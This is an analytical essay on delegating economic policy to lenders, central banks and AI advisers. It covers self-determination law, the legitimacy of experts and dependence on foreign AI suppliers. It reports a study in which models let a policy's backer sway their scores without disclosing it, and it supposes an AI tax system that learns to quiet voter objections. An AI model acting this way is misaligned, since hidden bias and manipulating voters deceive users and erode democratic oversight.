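Governments that borrow from the IMF or the World Bank often give up control in a different way, by agreeing to change their policies in return for money. The lender's requirements are called conditionality. The IMF usually pays in instalments, and before each one it checks whether the government has done what it agreed to do, such as keeping the deficit below a ceiling or ending a subsidy. From 1980 the World Bank also made "structural adjustment" loans, which could require a country to open up to trade, sell state companies or reform its taxes.

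Critics said this overrode national choice, and South Korea in 1997 is one of the clearest examples. The country was running out of foreign currency weeks before a presidential election. The IMF wanted the leading candidates to commit to the programme the outgoing government was negotiating, and they signed pledges of support. Koreans could still choose their president, but the main candidates had all accepted the same programme. In the IMF's defence, the loan would have been worth little to its lenders if the next president had abandoned the terms, and South Korea had asked for the money because the alternative looked worse.

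In other countries, the loan conditions had little effect. The economist Paul Collier pointed out that Kenya's government had promised the World Bank the same agricultural reform four times in fifteen years in return for money, and reversed it each time. Lenders were reluctant to withhold money because a borrower might then default on its earlier loans.

Some leaders wanted the IMF to impose conditions. James Vreeland, a political scientist, studied Uruguay's 1990 agreement with the IMF, which the government signed although it had little need for the loan. Vreeland argued that the president wanted budget cuts that domestic opponents could block, and that the agreement gave them more to lose by refusing. An outside adviser can therefore strengthen a leader against parliament while appearing to constrain both.

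### Why some reform programmes succeeded

David Dollar and Jakob Svensson's *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000) compared more than 200 World Bank adjustment programmes, roughly a third of which the bank's own evaluators had judged to be failures. It found that a few facts about a country's politics correctly predicted success or failure 75 percent of the time. Programmes did better under elected leaders and worse under leaders who had long been in power. Political instability made failure more likely, and ethnic divisions also affected the outcome.

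The lender's efforts seemed to make no difference. Dollar and Svensson found no link between a programme's success and the number of conditions, or the resources that the World Bank spent on preparing and supervising it. They had allowed for the possibility that staff may work harder on programmes already in trouble, which would make their work look useless or even harmful. They concluded that lenders should look for governments that already want reform, because lenders can't make a government want it.

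About a third of programmes failed, so someone who predicted success every time would have been right about two-thirds of the time. Predictions based on the political facts were right 75 percent of the time, a modest improvement that still left a quarter of the outcomes unexplained.

Later research also found a larger role for the lender. In *Good Countries or Good Projects?* (2013), Cevdet Denizer, Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay examined more than 6,000 World Bank projects. About 80 percent of the variation in results was between projects in the same country, which national politics alone can't explain, and it mattered which staff member was in charge. Many of these projects built things like roads and clinics, where a good manager can probably achieve more than in a fight over subsidies. But in a 2013 study of economic reform programmes, Lodewijk Smets, Stephen Knack and Nadia Molenaers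 found that the quality of a programme's design helped to explain its success.

Together, these studies suggest that good advice helps a government that wants to reform, but does much less to persuade a reluctant one. South Korea fits this quite well. Kim Dae-jung, who won the 1997 election, had talked about renegotiating the IMF's terms. Once in office, he adopted much of the programme as his own, and the country repaid the IMF early.

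Around 2000 the lenders began to stress "ownership", meaning that governments should take responsibility for designing and carrying out their reforms. In its 2002 guidelines, the IMF told staff to support this and to limit conditions to those a programme needed. It's unclear how much changed. Alexander Kentikelenis, Thomas Stubbs and Lawrence King collected 55,465 conditions from IMF loans to 131 countries between 1985 and 2014. They found that conditions requiring detailed reforms declined for a time and then returned. Ownership is also easy to fake, since a finance ministry that needs money quickly can put its own name on a plan the lender will like.

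### When delegation lasts

| Arrangement | How narrow is the goal? | Can outsiders check the results? | Who can take control back? | Support at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fuel-pricing formula | Very narrow | Yes, at the pump | Ministers, within days | Collapses when oil prices surge |
| Taylor rule | Inflation and output | Partly, as the output gap is an estimate | The central bank, which never gave it up | Some economists and legislators |
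| Independent central bank | Inflation, sometimes jobs too | Yes, after a year or two | The legislature, by changing the law | Often strong, especially after high inflation |
| Lender's conditions | Often broad, with many reforms at once | Partly | The government, if it can do without the money | Varies, and helps to predict success |

Of these arrangements, independent central banks come closest to lasting delegation. They have a fairly narrow goal, anyone can look up the result, and enough people in the country want them to succeed. Governments keep suspending fuel-pricing formulas, which have an even narrower goal and clearer results, so a narrow goal and clear results are evidently not enough to make delegation last.

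A democratic legislature would be reckless to delegate without keeping the power to take control back. That power works best when using it is slow and public. If ministers can overrule a formula in an afternoon, people will doubt their promise to follow it. A US president who wants to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve must state a reason, give notice and let the governor reply, which gives other people time to object.

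An AI system could meet the same conditions for a task like setting the monthly fuel price. Legislators would choose the goal, anyone could compare the results with it, and a public vote could end the arrangement. Legislators could also follow Rogoff's idea by giving the system an objective that puts more weight on low deficits than they do, which would counter their temptation to overspend before an election.

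The comparison is much weaker for a general AI adviser on the whole budget. Such an adviser would have no single target, and nobody could say after two years whether it had succeeded. A government that only consults the adviser also gains no credibility, because it can secretly ignore the advice.

An AI system is also much easier to alter than a central banker is to remove. Trump has spent more than a year trying to remove one Federal Reserve governor. A president who disliked an AI's recommendations could have someone change its instructions overnight without changing its name. To give an AI anything like a central bank's independence, a legislature would have to protect the AI's objective and instructions by law and require the government to publish every change.

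Central bankers can also answer for their decisions in person. When Warsh testified before a House committee in July 2026, a Democratic member asked whether he worked for Trump, and Warsh replied, "We’re an independent central bank", as Mena (2026) reported in *Takeaways from Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh’s first congressional testimony*. Members of Congress could ask an AI the same question, but if the White House wrote its instructions, its answer would tell them little, and they would do better to question the official who controls those instructions.

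The comparison with lenders partly favours AI. An AI adviser cannot withhold a loan, so a minister can refuse its plan without losing funding and has less reason to fake agreement. But the experience with ownership suggests that a ministry is unlikely to carry through a difficult plan just because it is good. Officials who received a finished reform from an AI might be no more committed to it than Kenya's government was to the World Bank's. They might do better to write the plan themselves and have the AI check it for mistakes.

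## Whether accepting AI advice conflicts with self-determination

A finance ministry that adopts a tax reform designed by an AI system may still have chosen the policy, even though it did not work the policy out itself. The main question in international law is whether the choice was free. The moral objections can apply even to a free choice, because a people could freely choose an arrangement that leaves it with little to decide.

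### What the law protects

The two UN human rights covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, have the same Article 1. Under it, peoples have a right of self-determination, by virtue of which they "freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". The right doesn't require them to invent their own policies, so a parliament that copies a neighbouring country's sales tax exercises it as fully as one that designs its own.

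Under Article 1 of the UN General Assembly's 1974 *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States*, every state may choose its economic system "in accordance with the will of its people", without outside interference, coercion or threats. Article 7 gives each state the right to choose the means and goals of its development, and makes it responsible for ensuring that its people participate fully in the process and benefits. Article 13 adds a right to benefit from advances in science and technology, which a government could cite in favour of using AI.

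Article 32 of the Charter forbids states to coerce each other by economic measures. But the Charter is a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty, and such resolutions do not bind states by themselves. It passed by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions (UN General Assembly, 1974). Brower (1975), a former US government lawyer, noted that the United States and certain other industrialised countries had objected vigorously. These countries were among those best able to apply economic pressure.

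The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered such pressure in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. It had also stopped its economic aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar import quota by 90 percent and imposed a trade embargo. The court held that no state may coerce another on matters that each may decide freely, such as the choice of an economic system. Supporting the contras broke this rule. The court was "unable to regard" the economic measures as a breach, but gave no reasons. It also found that the embargo violated a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries.

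### When advice becomes pressure

Advice that a government is free to refuse does not breach any of these texts, because it involves no coercion. Two other passages of the judgment support this conclusion. The court saw no obstacle to a state committing itself by agreement even to hold free elections, since a sovereign state may accept limits on its sovereignty. It also held that a state does not break international law by adopting any particular doctrine, such as communism. A state with that much freedom over its elections and economic system can presumably also choose to follow an AI's tax plan.

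Pressure from a foreign state on a government to follow a particular AI system's budget is harder to judge, because states and lawyers have never agreed on what counts as coercion short of force.

| What the foreign state does | Is it unlawful intervention? |
|---|---|
| Offers the system free and argues for it | No |
| Makes aid depend on following it | Probably not, after the Nicaragua judgment |
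| Bans trade until the government gives in | Disputed, though the court did not object to the US embargo on this ground |
| Secretly alters the system so that ministers cannot carry out the policy they chose | Possibly, if taking away a state's control counts as coercion |
| Threatens force or arms rebels | Yes |

The rule applies only between states, so a private supplier that threatened to withdraw its model would break the rule only if it was acting for a state. A specific treaty would probably protect a government from these kinds of pressure better than the rule does, as one did for Nicaragua over the embargo.

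Wu (2023), in *Challenging Paternalistic Interference*, argues that the law allows too much pressure on states to adopt policies that are supposedly for their own good. One example is Pakistan, where floods killed more than 1,700 people in 2022. The IMF's bailout terms the following year included higher taxes on natural gas and lower electricity subsidies. The prime minister called the conditions "beyond imagination" and said Pakistan would have to accept them. On the conventional view, this was lawful. Wu wants courts to consider the imbalance of power when deciding what counts as coercion. Wu's reasons are that good intentions can hide self-interest, outsiders are often arrogant about what they know, and a political community loses the chance to decide for itself.

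If a lender required a government to follow an AI's recommendations, all three concerns would apply, and the lender could present its own preferences as neutral calculation. Such a condition might also be worse than an ordinary one, such as a list of required tax rises, because the government would have to agree to future recommendations before it could read them.

### A tax system that never stops adjusting

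Mökander and Schroeder ask what would be wrong with an AI tax system even if nobody forced it on a country and it worked as intended. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's account of the modern state, in which calculation and efficient rules gradually replace tradition and personal judgement. Weber feared that such rules would trap people in an "iron cage".

In their thought experiment, a country already agrees that it wants to reduce economic inequality, which they admit is highly unlikely. Lawmakers define the goal as a number, perhaps using the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. They also decide which taxes, exemptions and credits the AI system may change, and what data it may use about people's income, wealth, attitudes and behaviour. The system then experiments and adjusts the taxes by itself.

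This would require all payments to be digital and linked to a national database, which even Sweden has not achieved. Mökander and Schroeder use it to show problems that audits and better engineering can't fix, because none of them comes from a malfunction. They do not recommend building it.

One problem is that the system gives no weight to anything outside its objective. Mökander and Schroeder's example is individual freedom, which conflicts with equality when the state takes more control over what people own. The system could also override smaller concerns. Suppose a heavy tax on inherited farmland would reduce inequality slightly but break up farms that families have worked for generations. If lawmakers left preserving those farms out of the objective, the system would impose the tax anyway.

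Lawmakers could add family farms to the objective or set limits, such as the one Mökander and Schroeder suggest to stop the system from making people equal by making everyone poor. But nobody can list everything that matters in advance, and some of it is hard to measure. For example, governments keep better records of how much money people have than of what they can do with it. Ordinary budgets neglect things too, but farmers can complain before a legislature votes, whereas a system that adjusts taxes continuously gives them no obvious moment to do so.

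Mökander and Schroeder also worry about what citizens owe each other. Many people see tax as their contribution to a shared society, but the system would treat taxpayers as a means to an end, taking as much as it could from each group and tracking how they reacted.

Evidence on attitudes to tax partly counters the view that accepting AI advice conflicts with self-determination. Research by Steinmo and D'Attoma found that people trust institutions and obey laws more where the rules are clear and the state applies them consistently. Most Swedes can file a tax return with a tap on their phone, and anyone can find out what others pay. Americans struggle with paperwork and suspect that others are getting a better deal from exemptions. An automated system without special exemptions might therefore strengthen people's sense of a common duty.

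The experiments would probably weaken it again. To learn how people respond, the system would have to tax similar people differently or keep changing what they pay. Two nurses on the same salary might pay different amounts because one was in a test group. It would be hard to persuade the nurse who paid more that the tax was a contribution to a shared society.

In the objection most directly about self-determination, Mökander and Schroeder argue that if an AI system shaped what people want, it would in effect be choosing the goals that were supposed to come from the people. Citizens might then stop seeing themselves as self-determining.

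Governments already try to change what people want, for instance with campaigns against smoking. It matters whether voters can still correct the policy. People who drive less because of a fuel tax can still vote against it. An AI system that learned which refunds and messages made voters stop objecting would weaken the main check on its own objective. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by denying the system any data on political attitudes, though it might still infer some of this information from people's behavior.

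Most of these problems arise because the system sets the taxes itself. If it only advised, parliament would still vote on each change and the system would not experiment on anyone, so the objections about obligation and preferences would be much weaker. The narrow objective would still be a problem, because the plan it recommended could still ignore family farms.

Mökander and Schroeder concede one benefit, that somebody has to state the goal openly, and this applies to advice as well. Few citizens understand the details of a tax code, but most can discuss whether taxes should aim for equal incomes, equal opportunities or the best result for the poorest. Stating the goal openly may also make agreement harder. A farmers' party and a trade union party can often agree on a budget without agreeing on the reasons for it. If they first had to settle how much a farmer's income counts compared with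 a nurse's, they might not agree on a budget.

### Choosing the goal and the tool

Supporters of AI advice can reply that a people that chooses its own goal and tool is exercising self-determination. A country that votes to reduce inequality and uses an AI system to work out how seems no less self-governing than one that votes for a bridge and hires an engineer. Forbidding it the tool would restrict its choices. Under the Nicaragua judgment, a sovereign state may accept limits, and legislatures have done so by making central banks independent.

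Bad policy restricts freedom too. If a government spends money on fuel subsidies that could have paid for clinics, a woman in a village without a clinic has fewer choices in life, however free the elections are. The economist Amartya Sen judges a society by what its people are able to do and be, and Mökander and Schroeder mention this "capabilities" approach as a possible goal for such a system. A country can also lose its independence through poverty, since a government that runs out of foreign currency has to accept its lenders' conditions. A government that follows good advice early enough might not need the loan.

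Mökander and Schroeder discuss Sparks and Jayaram's argument that automated rules make citizens less dependent on the arbitrary will of individual officials, and so deserve support for the same reasons as the rule of law. They accept this, but point out that inconsistent enforcement has also softened the effect of many laws. A tax officer, for example, can waive a fine for a widow who filed late. If the state applied every rule exactly as written, people might be uncomfortable with their own laws.

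The case for following AI advice is strong only as long as people can reverse the decision. A vote to follow an AI's tax plans does not express the will of those who reach voting age ten years later unless they can undo it. Greater prosperity would not make up for losing that power. Colonial governments claimed to know what would make the people they ruled better off, and even if they had been right, they would still have denied those people self-determination.

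### Finding out what to aim for

The comparison with an engineer holds only if people know what they want before the work begins, but in politics they often find out while making policy.

Suppose a parliament wants to reduce inequality, and a committee learns that the cheapest way is to tax inherited homes. Its members then hear from people who gave up work to nurse a parent and hoped to keep the house. They may realise that they object to large unearned fortunes more than to inequality itself, and change the goal. If an AI had delivered a finished plan that worked, inequality would have fallen without anyone discovering what the members most objected to. A government that let an AI choose the means would therefore also give up some of its control over the goals. Article 7 of the Charter fits this view, since it covers means as well as goals and calls for people to participate in the process.

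The same applies to the value of a top earner's dollar in the formula for the top tax rate. Few legislators could name that value, but many would have an opinion on whether a top rate of 57 or 73 percent is fair, and could work back from it to the value they place on the dollar.

AI could also help people discover their goals. If a system showed the committee three plans, with the effects of each on homeowners, farmers and tenants, its members might learn in a week what they would otherwise have learned only from a failed reform. The argument therefore counts much more against a single recommendation or a default than against analysis or a list of options. It is also more convincing for inheritance policy, because people are still working out what they think about inheritance, than for choosing which shipping containers customs officers should inspect, where hardly anyone will discover a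 new political value.

The argument also assumes that legislators debate policy in practice. If a ministry writes the budget and parliament sees it a few days before the vote, following AI advice would displace less debate.

### Being right does not make anyone the boss

Estlund's argument in *Democratic Authority* (2007) implies that an AI system would not gain the right to rule merely by understanding both the goals and the means of policy better than any parliament. He calls the belief that expertise alone gives someone that right the "expert/boss fallacy". We have good reason to listen to doctors because they know medicine, but their right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis, and Estlund denies that superior knowledge can provide it.

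*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument for elite rule that Estlund rejects: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. Many democrats deny the first or second premise. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and attacks the third. In his view, a justification for political power has to be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, including mistaken ones. Even if Catholic doctrine were true, Catholics would not be entitled to impose it on people who reasonably doubt it.

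Estlund applied this to economists in a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound. They discussed whether people who understand economics should have more votes, and whether a panel of economic experts should be able to review political decisions. Estlund replied that well-educated people might share a bias that nobody has identified yet. Reasonable citizens could therefore doubt that economists know best, even if economists do know best. Citizens have at least as much reason to doubt an AI system when they don't know what its training rewarded.

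Caplan pointed out that majorities boss people around too. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed and said that bosses can be legitimate, but that "because I know best" isn't a good enough reason for someone to be boss. Caplan responded in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that it is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test seemed close to circular. The charge would be fair if "reasonable" in that test simply meant "willing to accept democracy". Estlund excludes views that are crazy or vicious, such as the belief that one race should rule another, but admits that the boundary needs more work.

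In Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan describes the philosopher Jason Brennan's argument that uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote, and that rule by the well informed would be less unjust than universal suffrage. Even if Brennan is right, his argument is about which people should hold power, so it doesn't give an AI system a claim to power.

Estlund's account of authority compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer may not free a convicted prisoner just because the jailer thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict binds the jailer partly because trials tend to reach the right answer. A coin toss would be equally fair but would not justify locking anyone up. Similarly, a tax law that a properly working democracy passed after open debate can bind even the people it overtaxes. An AI's tax schedule might be more just than that law without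 being binding.

This account permits extensive use of AI advice. If democratic decisions have authority partly because they tend to be good ones, a parliament that uses better analysis strengthens its claim to obedience. A legislature could even pass a law letting an AI set certain taxes, as it lets a central bank set interest rates. Citizens would then have to pay because their representatives had passed the law, however accurate the system was.

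### When nobody elected the person who chose

No voter approved the UAE's decision to give an AI system an advisory seat in its cabinet. International law mostly lets a government speak for its state. The International Court of Justice said that outside help may be lawful when a government requests it, but not when only the opposition does. It also said that the US could not justify intervening in Nicaragua by claiming that the country was becoming a totalitarian dictatorship. A foreign power therefore could not lawfully use force to make an unelected ruler give up an AI adviser.

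That protects the country from foreigners, but it doesn't show that the people chose the adviser. The covenants give the right of self-determination to peoples, and the Charter refers to the will of the people. To adapt Estlund's example, the people are like a patient whose landlord has agreed to an operation. The patient has not consented, even if the operation goes well.

When a ruler follows AI advice without giving the people a say, the choice is the ruler's, however good the advice is. The people may have lost nothing if they had no say before the AI arrived, and they may gain a good deal if the advice leads to better hospitals and schools. The ruler could find out what they want by publishing the system's objective, letting people criticise it without fear and holding a free vote on whether to keep it.

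Elected governments can't take consent for granted either. If a finance minister secretly starts following an AI system's advice after an election, the people who voted for the minister's party did not choose that system. Unlike the subjects of an unelected ruler, they can remove the minister at the next election, but they can't hold the use of the system against the minister unless they know about it.

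## When the adviser is built and controlled abroad

A people can freely agree to let its government use an AI adviser and still depend on a foreign company to supply it. A few American and Chinese companies make the most capable models. These companies can influence a state that relies on them through the values and assumptions they train into a model, their power to change or withdraw it, and any access they have to officials' questions. Their own governments can also give them orders.

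### Do Chinese models carry American ideas?

Buying a Chinese model may not free a government from American influence. Tyler Cowen argued in *Will American soft power triumph through AI?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that the leading Chinese models "think like Westerners", except on questions that touch Chinese politics. He wrote that models learn mostly from Western text, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had very probably trained its model on the output of OpenAI's. He predicted that such models would gradually nudge even the Chinese Communist Party towards Western ways of thinking.

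In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys about morality to ten American and ten Chinese models, in English and in Chinese, 20 times each. One survey measures how much people care about things like loyalty and equality. The other asks whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. The researchers then compared the models' answers with those of about 6,200 people in the two countries.

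All the models answered more like the Americans than like the Chinese. On the second survey, their similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by about 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1. That gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was a Chinese citizen, made little difference.

This supports part of Cowen's claim. The Chinese government requires Chinese models to embed socialist values, yet on these questions a model's country of origin hardly affected its answers. But the study compared the models with people from only two countries, so they might resemble Canadians or Swedes even more than Americans. It also didn't cover economic policy, and someone's opinion of divorce is a poor predictor of their opinion of a wealth tax.

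The evidence on economics is thinner. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models, including one from France's Mistral, with a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. All five scored left of centre on economics in every language. That is not an obviously American position, since US voters elect governments on both sides of the centre. Each model's position also shifted with the language, so a finance ministry in Senegal that asks in French might get somewhat different advice from one in Ghana that asks the same model in English.

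*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that other researchers have found that Chinese models favour centralised government and Western models favour liberal democracy. It also argues that a model's apparent politics depend on the test. Cowen's hypothesis looks fairly strong for moral values but unproven for taxes and budgets.

### When the name of a backer changes the advice

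Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, used questions closer to those a ministry might ask. Four models scored two technical policies, a shared digital customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks, from 0 to 100. Only the name of the foreign power supporting each policy changed between descriptions.

| Model | US backing | EU backing | Chinese backing | Russian backing |
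|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| Gemini, asked to give reasons | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek, asked to give reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

DeepSeek scored the four backers about equally until Chupilkin asked it to justify its score. It then scored China 13 points lower than the United States and wrote that Russian backing "may signal ulterior motives". This fits Cowen's account of a Chinese model with Western habits. Asking for reasons had the opposite effect on Gemini, so officials can't assume that an explained score is fairer.

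The experiment was small, with ten runs for each combination of policy and backer. Some distrust may also be sensible, because whoever runs a customs platform could read the data on it. But the models took the backer into account without being asked to, and didn't report how much it affected their answers. On the customs platform alone, Gemini took off 27.5 points for Chinese backing and Claude Sonnet took off 8. A country choosing between a Chinese and a European system could remove the names, ask again, and see how much the answer changes.

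### What Washington switched off in 2026

Until 2026, it was mostly Europeans who worried that the US government might cut foreigners off from American AI. On June 12 of that year, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

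Anthropic could not distinguish foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the order gave no details of the security concern. It understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking, but did not think this justified withdrawing the model.

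*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by another law firm, Mayer Brown, calls the order unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in opinions published from 2009 to 2014 it had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The government lifted the controls on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By then it had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it approved a general release in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies now need government approval in practice. In August the White House reportedly completed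 a voluntary framework for new models but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models before their release, but in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest ones until US agencies had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, though the institute's director told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The US government restored the institute's early access in October.

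So far these restrictions have probably done little harm to economic policymaking. A ministry that used an older model to summarise budget bids would have been unaffected in June, and three weeks without the newest model would hardly delay a tax reform that takes a year to prepare. An order that covered every American model during a currency crisis would do much more harm, particularly to a ministry that no longer had the staff to work without them.

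Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, considers even that fear overblown. He thinks the June order was a hasty reaction to a security report, and that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have ways to do so that hurt the US less than shutting off its most profitable companies. He may well be right about the motive, but a finance ministry loses the model either way, and it can't predict which security reports will alarm Washington.

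### A quieter change

A supplier can also change a model without withdrawing it, and may do so for non-political reasons. The South Korean pension savers ended up with different portfolios depending on which OpenAI model advised them. If a ministry's supplier replaced one such model with the other, the advice could change and the ministry might see only a new version number.

The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's content before approving its release. It gives no evidence that this has happened, but points to President Trump's executive order against "woke AI". If a company adjusted a model to satisfy American politicians, the change could reach every foreign ministry that used the model. Officials could detect some changes by asking the model the same policy questions every month, but they would still have to work out whether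 a new answer was an improvement.

### How European governments responded

The European Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, responded that Europe was "not a security risk" and needed to depend less on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Politicians in several countries called for European models as powerful as the American ones. Austria's digital minister instead proposed inviting Anthropic to establish itself in the EU, as Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports.

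The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips and minerals. Reiners reports that when Roberto Viola, the EU's senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, he first asked for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but did not get even an informal one.

British officials had worried about this dependence before the June order. In almost every interview for his April 2026 article, Dunn asked whether it was paranoid to think that Britain was handing power to models built in the United States and China. Even the keenest supporters of AI agreed the argument was reasonable. One person who had worked on government AI at the highest level described a struggle among the engineers who build the models, the billionaires who own them and the politicians who want to control them.

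This testimony comes from people whose names and jobs readers can't check, and they were answering a question that invited agreement. None of them described a decision that a foreign supplier had changed. But their answers do show that people close to the work took the risk seriously while the Treasury was expanding its use of a tool that runs on American models. A month before the article appeared, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had said that Britain should adopt AI faster than any other major economy.

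The British government accepts that it depends on foreign technology but thinks it can manage this. After Washington restored early access to new AI models in October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was still "very confident" that the institute would get the next models. He also planned to argue that Britain should develop more technology itself, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

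### What a supplier can learn from questions

Suppose a central bank asks a foreign chatbot how to devalue its currency by 20 percent without causing a run on the banks. Even with no secret document attached, anyone who read the question could make a large profit by selling the currency first. A finance ministry's question about which debts it could stop paying would reveal just as much to its creditors.

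There is little public evidence about whether suppliers read such questions. Anthropic said in a June statement that it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. That is a reasonable security measure, but it means the company holds a month of its customers' questions. Storing the data in the government's own country doesn't fully solve the problem, because the cloud company's home country may still be able to obtain it under its own laws, for example in a serious criminal investigation.

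### What states can do about it

The most obvious remedy is sovereign AI: models, data and computing that a state controls and can run without a foreign supplier's consent. Few states can afford this for the most advanced models. Mistral, Europe's leading contender, was reportedly trying in June to raise €3 billion, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports that Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in several companies, has about €500 million, a sixth of that sum.

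European researchers disagree about whether Europe should try to build its own rival models. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for a joint effort like the one that created the aircraft maker Airbus. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen points out that Mistral has fallen far behind and that Europe lacks the data centres and electricity needed. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks that Europe can't build rivals to Fable or Mythos and should secure access through contracts backed by trade policy. A contract would not have preserved access in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers, so Röttger's plan depends mostly on the trade threats.

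Even a state that builds its own model usually needs American chips. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The US government fears that chips sent to these countries could end up in China. A Brazilian ministry that controls its own data and model could therefore still need US permission for the computers.

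However, economic advice may not require the most advanced AI models. The European Central Bank's inflation model, for instance, works without a chatbot. In Stanford HAI's *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* (2026), Alex Pentland of MIT says that most smaller countries want focused systems for things like trade, banking and public services.

A cheaper remedy is an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The developer can't switch off that copy, change it or see what officials ask it. But the copy keeps the values it learned in training. The best open-weight models are also mostly Chinese. Reiners judges models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi comparable to American ones and much cheaper to run. In Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*,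 the AI researcher Andrew Ng says closed American models are still ahead, but African countries use Chinese models far more widely.

Chinese models also have built-in censorship, but ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* finds that this has not stopped their spread. An official could probably ignore the censorship when designing a sales tax, but should be more careful when asking about the terms of a Chinese loan. The companies also have no obligation to release the next version, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in The Decoder that nobody should count on them doing so.

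Middle-sized states could also pool their money. The EU and Canada are looking for ways to work together on alternatives to American AI. India offers other countries a set of digital public services that each can adapt, and claims about a dozen have signed up. A small member of such a project would at least have a say in how it was run. But the members would have to agree on what an economic adviser should aim for, which may be difficult for countries that can't agree on a common tax policy.

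Consulting several rival models is the easiest remedy to start quickly. If three advisers each independently make a certain mistake one time in ten, all three will make it together only one time in a thousand. If they learned the mistake from the same text, they will make it together one time in ten. The studies by Haslett and colleagues and Chupilkin suggest that American and Chinese models share some leanings, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

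| Remedy | Foreign values | Withdrawal | Sight of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national model | Reduced, if the state chooses its own training data | Low risk, apart from chips | None for foreign suppliers |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Remain, though further training can change some | Not possible for the downloaded copy | None, if the state runs it itself |
| A shared project | Members negotiate them | Depends on the partners | Depends on who runs it |
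| Several rival models | Remain where the models agree | Less harmful, as others keep working | Worse, as every supplier sees the question |

A ministry could combine these remedies by running an open-weight model on its own computers for sensitive questions and comparing answers from several foreign models for the rest.

### Why poorer countries can check least

The World Bank doubts that developing countries should try to be self-sufficient in AI. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says that they can benefit from AI without building trillion-dollar models, as long as they adapt it to local languages and institutions. Chip projects rarely match the scale of established producers, and a local data centre may still need foreign hardware and software. Data centres also cause political trouble, as in Johor, Malaysia, where residents have protested against their rapid spread. When many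 countries each build their own chips, data centres and models, they lose the economies of scale that make AI cheap, and small countries lose the most.

The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if they close gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. A ministry with five economists gains far more from cheap analysis than one with five hundred.

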